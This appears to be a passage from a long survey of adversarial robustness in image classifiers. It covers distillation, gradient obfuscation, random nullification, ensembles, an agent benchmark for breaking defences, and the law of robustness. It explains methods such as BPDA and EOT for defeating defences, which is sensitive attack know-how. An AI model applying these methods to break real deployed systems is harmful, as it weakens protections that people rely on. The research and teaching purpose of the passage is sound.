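| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21% → 93.26% | 66.41% → 67.68% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

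The gains are consistent, though small when synthetic images are plentiful. The improvement from 71.31% to 72.03% is about four times the variation between runs, so it is probably real. But Wu and colleagues reached 72.52% with the same architecture and no alignment by training three times as long. The method helps most without synthetic images, adding 2.4 points of robustness and 4.6 of clean accuracy.

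Huang and colleagues tested whether features from a network trained on noisy images could replace the diffusion model's features as the alignment target. They used the same kind of network but trained it to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. With one million synthetic images, this gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, lower than the 63.35% reached without alignment. Converting the diffusion model into a classifier and training it adversarially gave only 55.76%, and each pass through the data took 35% longer.

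On ImageNet, with four million synthetic images, alignment raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B from 54.34% to 56.42% and that of a ViT-B/16 from 54.88% to 55.53%. Both networks started from DINOv3 weights, which Meta had trained on a far larger collection of unlabelled images, so these results draw on much more data than ImageNet and the synthetic images.

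## Can extra components make a network harder to attack?

Adversarial training makes each training step take about nine times as much computation and usually lowers clean accuracy. Adding a component to an ordinary network might avoid both problems, since training would not involve generating attacks. The defences that Wang and colleagues listed under model complexity in 2016 were of this kind. Many others followed, but the best known lost most of their reported robustness against attacks designed for them.

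### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation uses a version of softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one pushes them towards 0 and 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, built a defence from this in four steps:

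1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are called soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. A handwritten 7 that looks a little like a 1 might be labelled 80% "7" and 15% "1". Papernot and colleagues hoped that a network trained on such labels would learn a smoother function, less sensitive to small changes in the input. On MNIST, the success rate of their attack fell from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

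Changing the temperature in the last step can produce a fall like this by itself. Suppose that at T = 100 the second network makes the correct class nine times as probable as the next most probable class. The gap between their raw scores is then 100 × ln 9, or about 220. At T = 1 the same gap makes the correct class 9¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁹⁵) times as probable as the other. The other class's probability is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use, so it rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein later found the same fault in another defence.

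Lowering the temperature rescales the network's scores without changing its answers, so it cannot remove any adversarial examples. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from the soft labels.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) based their attack on a network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. They searched for the smallest change to the input that would give a chosen wrong class the highest score. The gap between two scores has a usable gradient however large the scores are, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

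Wang and colleagues were right that an attacker could train a distilled substitute, but a white-box attacker doesn't need one.

### Autoencoders in front of the classifier

An attacker's changes resemble noise, so one possible defence is to filter them out with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted ones. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained autoencoders on adversarial examples and found that the autoencoders removed much of the adversarial noise.

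Gu and Rigazio then attacked their own defence. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, so an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. The new adversarial examples needed smaller changes to the input than those that had fooled the classifier alone.

Adding an autoencoder as a filter could make a classifier easier to attack. The autoencoder learns to undo the kinds of changes used in training, but this doesn't prevent it from magnifying others. If it shrinks most small changes but magnifies those in one direction by 50%, an attacker who finds that direction needs only two thirds of the original change to have the same effect on the classifier.

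Their response was the deep contractive network, which drops the separate filter and adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖²

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, and each term measures how much that output changes when the previous layer's output changes slightly. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' sensitivities, so keeping each one small limits the total. Penalising each layer separately also takes less computation than calculating the output's sensitivity to every pixel. Gu and Rigazio reported better robustness with little loss of accuracy, though the penalty only controls the network's behaviour very close to the training images. The penalty is more like DataGrad, the slope penalty that Wang and colleagues classed as adversarial training, than like an autoencoder, because it adds no parts to the finished network.

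Later filters did no better when gradients could pass through them. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an attacker can often defeat a smooth preprocessor by computing gradients through the combined network. Designers who knew this began to use components that blocked gradients.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Wang and colleagues had made this an explicit aim. In their paper on obscurity, they assumed that an attacker would find adversarial examples by calculating derivatives, because any efficient alternative would be hard to find. Athalye and colleagues showed how to attack such defences by describing three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way to overcome each.

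Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and at the points where the code jumps the derivative does not exist.

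The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but when computing the gradient replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, a ramp can replace each jump. For a filter that returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can simply pretend that the filter does nothing:

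∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

where g is the filter and f is the classifier. The result is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps. It matters that the forward pass uses the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack was much weaker and in one case failed completely.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be a poor guide to the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients.

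Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies many factors together, and the product can become too small or too large to use. If the loop moves every image onto some restricted set, the attacker can avoid this problem with a change of variable, searching only among images already in that set. The loop leaves those images unchanged, so the attacker no longer has to differentiate through it.

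Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence's gradients are misleading:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

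In each case, an attacker with more information or more freedom does no better than one with less. These signs are useful, but Athalye and colleagues warn that they may miss some cases.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues investigated how common the problem was among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They attacked the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, each under the threat model its designers had stated.

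| Defence | What it does | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each pixel in ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean images | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects suspicious inputs from their distance to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
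| Random resizing and padding | Alters the size and position of the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples from an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

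The last column is not a ranking of the defences, because the budgets differ. The important comparison is between each defence's result and its original claim. Thermometer encoding had scored 50% without adversarial training, PixelDefend 46%, and random resizing 32.8%. The strongest input transformations had kept more than 60% accuracy.

Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and Defense-GAN partially, with an attack that worked 45% of the time. They also showed that adversarial examples exist among the images Defense-GAN can generate, so even a perfect version of it would let them through. Its remaining 55% comes from the imperfect way it searches for a matching image. (Defense-GAN and PixelDefend are close relatives of dimensionality reduction, and a later section deals with defences that project or purify the input.)

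Athalye and colleagues did not need to attack the detector, because it already failed on adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Both forms of adversarial training survived, although the cascade version's reported accuracy was only 16% at about half the usual perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues' network contains no component that blocks or randomises the gradient, and their evaluation had already included tests for all the warning signs. Gradient attacks succeed on many images, as expected for a network that is only partly robust. Training also depends on informative gradients, since PGD has to find damaging changes for the network to learn from. This doesn't always keep the gradients informative, as one-step training and some TRADES runs showed, but tests with AutoAttack later confirmed that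 it did for this network.

Researchers were still proposing obfuscated gradients as a defence several years later. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) describes artificial neurons with an oscillating component that resisted attacks better than a standard kind of spiking neuron. It attributes the improvement to gradients so steep that they vanish or explode. If that explanation is right, the adversarial examples probably still exist, and an attack that doesn't rely on those gradients should find them.

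### Random feature nullification

The malware paper by Wang and colleagues proposed a random defence of its own. Random feature nullification places a layer in front of the network that sets a random selection of input values to zero. In training, it works like this:

1. For each input, draw a share p from a normal distribution with a chosen mean μ and a standard deviation of 0.05.
2. Make a mask of ones and zeros in which a share p of the entries, in random positions, are zeros.
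3. Multiply the input by the mask, entry by entry, and train the network on the result.

With μ = 0.5, the layer blanks out about 392 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. When the network is in use, the share is fixed at μ, but the positions are still random. Dropout, a common training technique, by contrast switches off neurons at random during training and leaves them all on afterwards.

Wang and colleagues presented this as a theoretical guarantee. They argued that the random mask makes it impossible to compute the derivative of the masked input with respect to the original input, which an attacker needs. An attacker can at best guess a mask and compute changes to the input for that mask. The real mask then removes some of those changes, so the attack is distorted and no longer the most effective one.

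The layer's derivative is easy to compute for any particular mask because it is the mask itself, 1 where the layer keeps a value and 0 where it blanks one out. An attacker can draw many masks and average the gradients. The attacker can also change every pixel. If the layer blanks out half the pixels, half of those changes survive, compared with about a quarter of all possible changes when the attacker changes only the pixels kept by a guessed mask.

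For a linear classifier with its threshold at zero, the mask achieves little on average. If the layer keeps a share 1 − p of the inputs, the average score is (1 − p)(w·x), and an attacker can shift that average by at most (1 − p)ε‖w‖₁. The mask shrinks both by the same factor. The attacker's best change depends only on the signs of the weights, so it is the same for every mask, and the attacker doesn't need to know which mask is used. Training with masks can still help by leading the network to different weights.

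The experimental results looked very good. Wang and colleagues attacked each trained network with FGSM at several budgets. These are the accuracies at the smallest, 0.15:

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.43% | 8.19% | 73.59% | 19.48% |
| Dropout | 98.61% | 19.51% | 81.07% | 17.43% |
| Adversarial training | 97.46% | 67.68% | 80.62% | 33.97% |
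| Feature nullification | 96.78% | 83.69% | 74.02% | 67.85% |
| Both | 96.11% | 91.28% | 74.12% | 71.03% |

They also reported gains for a malware detector. However, the CIFAR-10 figures are implausibly high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.15 is about 38/255, almost five times the 8/255 used in today's standard test. Even the best adversarially trained networks keep only about 75% accuracy at 8/255, so a small network from 2017 is very unlikely to have kept 68% at 38/255. A weak attack better explains the result, since FGSM takes only one step and a single random mask gives it a noisy gradient.

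A nullification rate of just 10%, meaning that a tenth of the pixels were blanked out, gave 55.87% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, nearly three times the standard network's score. At that rate at least four fifths of the attacker's changes remain, so erasing them can't account for much of the gain. The networks also differed in width, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Athalye and colleagues did not test feature nullification, but they tested stochastic activation pruning, a similar defence that drops neurons inside the network. Its designers had also evaluated it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used a longer attack, averaged ten gradients at every step, and corrected a numerical fault caused by division by very small numbers. This reduced the network's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The attack succeeded consistently despite the randomness,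 since accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10% when an image counted as misclassified only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

Attackers defeated random resizing and padding in the same way. They averaged over a sample of the random choices, so they did not need to cover every possible choice, which the defence's designers had considered computationally impossible.

A network trained with masks might hold up somewhat better than these did, but only attacking it would show how much. Wang and colleagues are wrong to claim that such an attack is impossible. In their own results, FGSM with a budget of 0.35 made the nullification network misclassify 39% of MNIST digits and 59% of CIFAR-10 images.

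### Ensembles of different networks

If one network can be fooled, several different ones might be harder to fool together. An ensemble averages the outputs of its members or takes a vote. (Ensemble adversarial training, despite its name, produces a single network.)

Extra components can help if their errors differ enough to cancel out. In the example from Schmidt and colleagues, averaging ten noisy training examples made a fragile linear classifier robust. Adding the scores of ten classifiers, each built from a different example, would work equally well, because the sum has the same weights as the averaged classifier up to a constant factor. The errors in the ten sets of weights are independent, so they mostly cancel. Ten classifiers built from the same example would be identical, so combining them would gain nothing.

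Real ensembles are closer to the second case. Their members usually learn from the same images and end up with similar weaknesses, which is why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ensembles are also straightforward to attack, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. An attacker can therefore run PGD on the whole ensemble, with computation proportional to the number of members.

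He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. Two were built from parts intended to complement each other, but the researchers found small changes to the input that defeated all three. Athalye and colleagues cite this work for their rule of thumb that an ensemble is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

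Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 were ensembles as well. One was trained to make its members differ in which wrong answers they rated most likely. The other combined networks that compute with different numerical precision. MixedNUTS, which blends an accurate network with a robust one, has resisted attacks better, but its robust member was adversarially trained.

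### Why designers kept missing the attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* focuses on how the thirteen teams' adaptive attacks on their own defences went wrong. Some teams attacked only one part of the defence, or chose a loss that could rise without bringing the input closer to being misclassified. Others stopped an attack before it converged. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the complete defence and complicating it only when there is a reason to.

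One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, shows why a fixed set of tests is not enough. It keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. As the input changes, different neurons make the top k, so the network's output jumps. The gradient is accurate only in a tiny neighbourhood, so following it is useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the general slope by sampling many nearby points, and robust accuracy fell almost to zero. The component is not random and has a derivative almost everywhere, so someone who checked only for randomness or missing derivatives would have missed the problem.

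The attacker also has the easier job, because one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas the designer has to show that no attack within the budget can work.

### The case for added components

The failures above were against attackers who knew the defence and had time to study it. Many attackers don't, and in Wang and colleagues' test, distillation did work against those who used an ordinary network as their substitute. Athalye and colleagues say that image quilting, one of the input transformations, may also be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. This protection lasts only while the details stay secret, and under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy.

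Extra components can also increase the computation an attack needs. Averaging a gradient over ten random draws takes roughly ten times the computation of an ordinary gradient. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. This is surely right if the attacker has a copy of the network, but a tenfold increase could matter more to someone who can only send queries to an online service, particularly if the service limits the number of queries.

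A more ambitious approach is to add a component to an adversarially trained network in the hope of getting the benefits of both. Feature nullification seemed to achieve this, as the table above shows, but only under a weak attack. In the combinations that Athalye and colleagues tested with stronger attacks, the extra component either added no robustness or reduced it. PixelDefend made an adversarially trained network no more robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy under attack of 80% on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone in the same comparison.

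The thermometer result arose because the component also hid the gradient from the training attack, so the network learned to resist weak adversarial examples. MeanSparse, which engineers add after training, avoids that problem but still showed no gain once evaluators used better gradients. A component is more likely to help if the training attack can get useful gradients through it, as with the penalties and alignment terms that researchers add to adversarial training.

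### Can AI agents find the attacks?

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and researchers propose defences faster than experts can test them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that later work has shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. Breaking one more defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so papers on attacks tend to break eight or more at a time. As a result, many individual defences have never faced a serious attack.

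Their benchmark measures whether AI agents (language models that can write and run code) could do this work. They began with 612,495 research papers, narrowed these to 211 defences with public code, and tried to run each one. They could not get most of them working within a few hours, usually because the code needed outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a self-study course on evaluating robustness.

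An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within the usual perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. The agents could not be expected to break every defence by this rule, because Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

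The agents work through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences in the March 2025 version of the paper, got this far:

| Task | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

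Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Other failures came from obfuscated gradients, which are little help in finding an attack and which the agents never correctly worked out how to fix. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which was technically a gradient but useless for an attack.

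Scores rose quickly over the following months. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke nearly as many of the simplified defences as Opus 4 (75%) but only 13% of the published ones, so skill with simplified code did not carry over to research code.

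A successful attack in the benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because the benchmark's builders sometimes used simplified versions of the defences or poorly chosen settings. The scores are also old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's page of attack logs, covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have improved greatly since then, so 37% probably understates what they could break now. Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks can't be automated already looks too pessimistic, at least for defences with familiar mistakes.

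### An oscillating network from 2026

New components are still hard to judge. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, for example, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) claim high robustness for a network trained without adversarial examples. In their method, oscillatory predictive learning, each neuron is an arrow of fixed length that can rotate. The input and neighbouring arrows pull on each arrow over three blocks of three updates each. If an attacker disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may turn them back.

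The network first trains without labels to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way. Habibi and colleagues estimate that this takes 358 times less computation than training the network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

The arrows start in random positions, so the defence is a randomised one. Habibi and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 in several ways, all at 8/255:

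| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomised defences, 20 draws per gradient | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps, 5 draws per gradient | 76.10% |
| PGD examples computed on a separate ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The reported robust accuracy is 76.63%, averaged over five networks. If this were the true figure, the network would beat every adversarially trained one, even though it needs little compute. The attacks take the network's randomness into account, unlike those used in the original evaluation of activation pruning. But none of them was designed for the oscillating neurons, so the evaluation was only partly adaptive. The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences also contains just two attacks, both forms of PGD.

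In the last row of the table, an attack computed on an unrelated network did more damage than a white-box attack, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Thermometer encoding had shown the same pattern, with 67% accuracy under a transfer attack and 80% under its designers' white-box attack. A better attack later reduced its accuracy to 30%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure. That figure already overstates robustness, since an attacker can choose the transfer attack, which leaves accuracy at no more than about 70.6%.

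They argue that the gradients are informative, because PGD was more effective with more steps and Square Attack was less effective than AutoAttack. Both results count in the network's favour, as does its better accuracy on images with noise, blur and other natural damage. The two attack results are weaker evidence than the transfer result, though, because an attack that uses partly misleading gradients could still beat one that uses none.

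In the successful network tested by Habibi and colleagues, the arrows rotate in two dimensions. With four dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two dimensions force neighbouring neurons to align so closely that an attacker can't move them separately. It's also possible that the two-dimensional network has many of the same adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead to them.

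Someone could test this by computing adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network, where PGD works almost perfectly, and trying them on the two-dimensional one. The four-dimensional network would be a much closer substitute than a ResNet-50. The standard AutoAttack, with all four of its attacks, would apply directly to a version of the network without random starting positions, which scored 76.81% under the same protocol.

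## Does a larger network resist attacks better?

A network can also be made more complex by adding weights rather than components. A larger network resists attacks better, but mainly when it is adversarially trained, and each further increase in size helps less. A theorem also suggests that a network needs a great many weights to fit noisy data smoothly, though having them does not guarantee a smooth fit.

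### Size with and without adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, with a version whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
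| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, the wide network did slightly better under attack but still failed on almost every image under PGD. With PGD training, the extra width added two points of accuracy under PGD and eight points of clean accuracy, so much of the benefit of size was a smaller loss of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness.

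On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD, they gave every digit the same answer. This is the easiest way to be stable for a network that can't represent anything better, as it is under TRADES with a very large β.

Resisting attacks can require a more complicated function. Suppose two red points lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a blue point lies at (2, 1). The straight line y = 0.5 separates the colours. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.6, each point can move anywhere within a square around its original position. The red squares reach up to y = 0.6, and the blue square between them reaches down to y = 0.4. No linear classifier can separate the red squares from the blue one, even though they don't overlap, because the boundary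 has to dip in the middle.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks resist attacks better without adversarial training. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, sums up Mądry and colleagues' result as "capacity alone helps". But *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which tested networks that label every pixel of an image, found that attacks affected a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 512.6-megabyte one. Neither the largest network nor the most accurate one was the most robust. These networks differed in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

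*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) widened a single network design. Wider networks resisted standard gradient attacks better, but not the attack that Carlini and Wagner had used to break defensive distillation. One possible explanation is that larger networks are more confident, so their cross-entropy gradients are closer to zero. This would weaken the standard attacks but not Carlini and Wagner's, which works on the network's raw scores. If so, some of the apparent benefit of size in ordinary networks is another case of obfuscated gradients.

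Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in Inception v3, their ImageNet classifier, from half to twice the usual number. Robustness peaked at an intermediate size without adversarial training, but kept rising with size when the networks were adversarially trained. With twice the usual number of filters, the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate on one-step adversarial examples as on clean images. However, these networks were trained on one-step attacks, and Inception v3 had learned to make such attacks produce weaker adversarial examples. The larger networks may only have been better at this. Under multi-step attacks, robustness still rose with size, with some exceptions.

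### The law of robustness

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem, the universal law of robustness, that relates a model's size to its smoothness. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Take n training examples with d values each, scaled so that two typical inputs are about 1 apart, and a model with p weights. If the model's squared error on the training labels is lower than the noise in those labels by an amount s, then with high probability

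L ≥ constant × s × √(nd/p)

apart from a logarithmic factor. A model generally needs about n weights just to fit n labels. With p = n, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of order √d. To bring it down to order 1, the model needs about nd weights, which is d times as many.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is 153.6 million. A model with only 50,000 weights that fitted noisy labels would have a Lipschitz constant of order √3,072, or about 55.

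The theorem rests on three assumptions, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and later papers restate:

- The labels contain some noise that nobody could predict from the input, and the model fits part of it.
- The weights have a limited size, and small changes to them make only small changes to the output.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant.

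Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of many variables is nearly constant over most inputs. It holds for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution or spread evenly over a sphere. Nobody has shown that it holds for photographs.

The proof sets the number of available models against the small chance that any one of them fits the noise:

1. Choose a single function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its outputs typically differ from their average by only about L/√d.
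2. To fit the noise, those outputs have to be higher where noise raised the label and lower where noise reduced it. The function was fixed in advance, so any such agreement is luck. The probability that it reaches s on average over n examples is roughly exp(−nds²/L²), leaving out constants.
3. A model with p adjustable weights can be infinitely many functions, but a grid of about exp(p) of them, again ignoring a logarithmic factor, comes close to all the others.
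4. The probability that any function on the grid fits the noise is therefore at most about exp(p − nds²/L²). This is close to zero unless L² is at least about nds²/p, which is the law.

The figure of 154 million is only a rough scale. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives explicit constants, but they are very loose. Its version of the bound has a leading factor of s/512 and requires ns² to be at least 4,096·ln(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With n = 50,000 and δ = 5%, s must be at least 0.69, on a scale where the noise can't exceed 1. Even then, the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant for a model with 50,000 weights is below 0.04 if c is 1. A function that goes from −1 to 1 between two typical inputs has a Lipschitz constant of about 2, so the proved bound rules out nothing of interest at this size.

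### Why the law is not a recipe

The law gives a lower limit on L, and a large model's L can be far above it. Mądry and colleagues' wide network was much larger than their standard one, but after ordinary training it still misclassified 96.5% of images under PGD. The extra weights make a smooth fit possible, but whether the network learns one depends on the training method.

The law also doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise. Many of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks are trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images and never come close to fitting them all, so we can learn little about how robust they can be by comparing their size with 154 million parameters.

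Dimensionality reduction does not necessarily lower the factor d. As with a linear classifier, a fixed compression and the network after it form a single model of the original pixels, still with p weights. If the original images satisfy the assumptions and the whole system fits the noisy labels, the law applies to it with d = 3,072. Compressing each CIFAR-10 image to 200 numbers would then leave nd at 154 million rather than reducing it to 10 million.

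A better reason to think 154 million is too high is that photographs may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. In that case, d should be the dimension of the surface. If that were 30, nd would be only 1.5 million.

### From smooth functions to classifiers

A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. Its raw scores have one, but multiplying them all by 100 makes the constant 100 times as large without moving the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore define a classifier's stability, S, as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer.

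Their theorem covers a finite collection of classifiers, and p now stands for the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it. This fits real networks reasonably well, since a computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits. A network with 32-bit weights has p equal to about 22 times its number of weights. Suppose that even the best classifier in the collection makes some mistakes on new data, and that one of them has a training error lower than that minimum by s. If p is at least n and d is large, then roughly

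S ≤ constant × (1/s) × √(p/(nd))

With p = n, the stability is of order 1/√d, or about 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Bringing it back to order 1 requires p of about nd.

In von Berg and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable and more accurate on test images. This supports the theory, but stability is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which does not determine robust accuracy. If half of a classifier's inputs lie almost on the boundary and half lie 2 units away, its stability is about 1, the same as for a classifier whose inputs all lie 1 unit away. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 units could change the first classifier's answer on half the inputs and the second's on none.

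Bubeck and Sellke also left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts with an upper bound on training error under attack. If a model has squared training error R and Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who can move each input by a distance ρ can raise the training error to at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, the error under attack can't be lower than the noise variance σ².

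Suppose σ² = 0.25, R = 0.16, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05. Under attack, the training error is at most (0.4 + 0.05)² = 0.2025, but the test error is at least 0.25. A smoother model limits how much the attack can affect the training error but doesn't lower the minimum test error, so it can look more robust in training than it is. This happens because the model has fitted noise, and making it larger and smoother doesn't undo that.

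More and colleagues then ask whether measuring error under attack changes the law. They use the version from *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, which does not assume isoperimetry and gives a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d). The order of the bound stays the same for the whole class of smooth functions, but for the subset with low error it depends on the size of the attack. The bound has limited practical value in either case, because n^(1/d) is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Without some assumption about how images are distributed, the large number of dimensions makes the bound almost independent of the amount of data.

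### Width, depth and where the weights go

Two networks with the same number of weights can have very different shapes. WideResNets process an image in three stages, and each stage has twice as many filters as the one before and works on an image half as wide and half as high. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its number of filters, so a layer in the last stage has 16 times as many weights as one in the first. If the stages are equally deep, the last one has about three quarters of the weights.

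Widening a network adds more weights than deepening it by a similar factor. According to sizes listed by Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-28-4 has 6 million weights. Making it about three times as deep raises this to 20 million, and making it three times as wide raises it to 53 million.

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) narrowed one stage of WideResNet-34-10 at a time and trained each version adversarially on CIFAR-10. Reducing the width factor from 10 to 4 in either of the first two stages made the network less robust. A similar reduction in the last stage could make it more robust, though going from 4 to 2 made it less so. Removing layers had a similar effect. The last stage holds most of the network's weights, and in this design it had more than it needed.

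*RobArch* (2023) found much the same in a four-stage network based on ResNet-50. The standard version has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its stages, and the most robust arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1. Networks with five or six stages were significantly less robust. Combining three width changes that had each looked best on its own made the network worse.

A smaller last stage may help by reducing overfitting. The last stage holds most of the network's weights, and CIFAR-10 is a small dataset for adversarial training. If overfitting is the reason, the advantage should shrink when the network trains on millions of synthetic images.

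### Growing a network during training

In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) widen a small network during training. They start with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks each have a quarter of their usual internal width, then widen one block by about 15% at regular intervals. The weights leading out of the new channels start at zero, so the network's outputs don't change when it grows.

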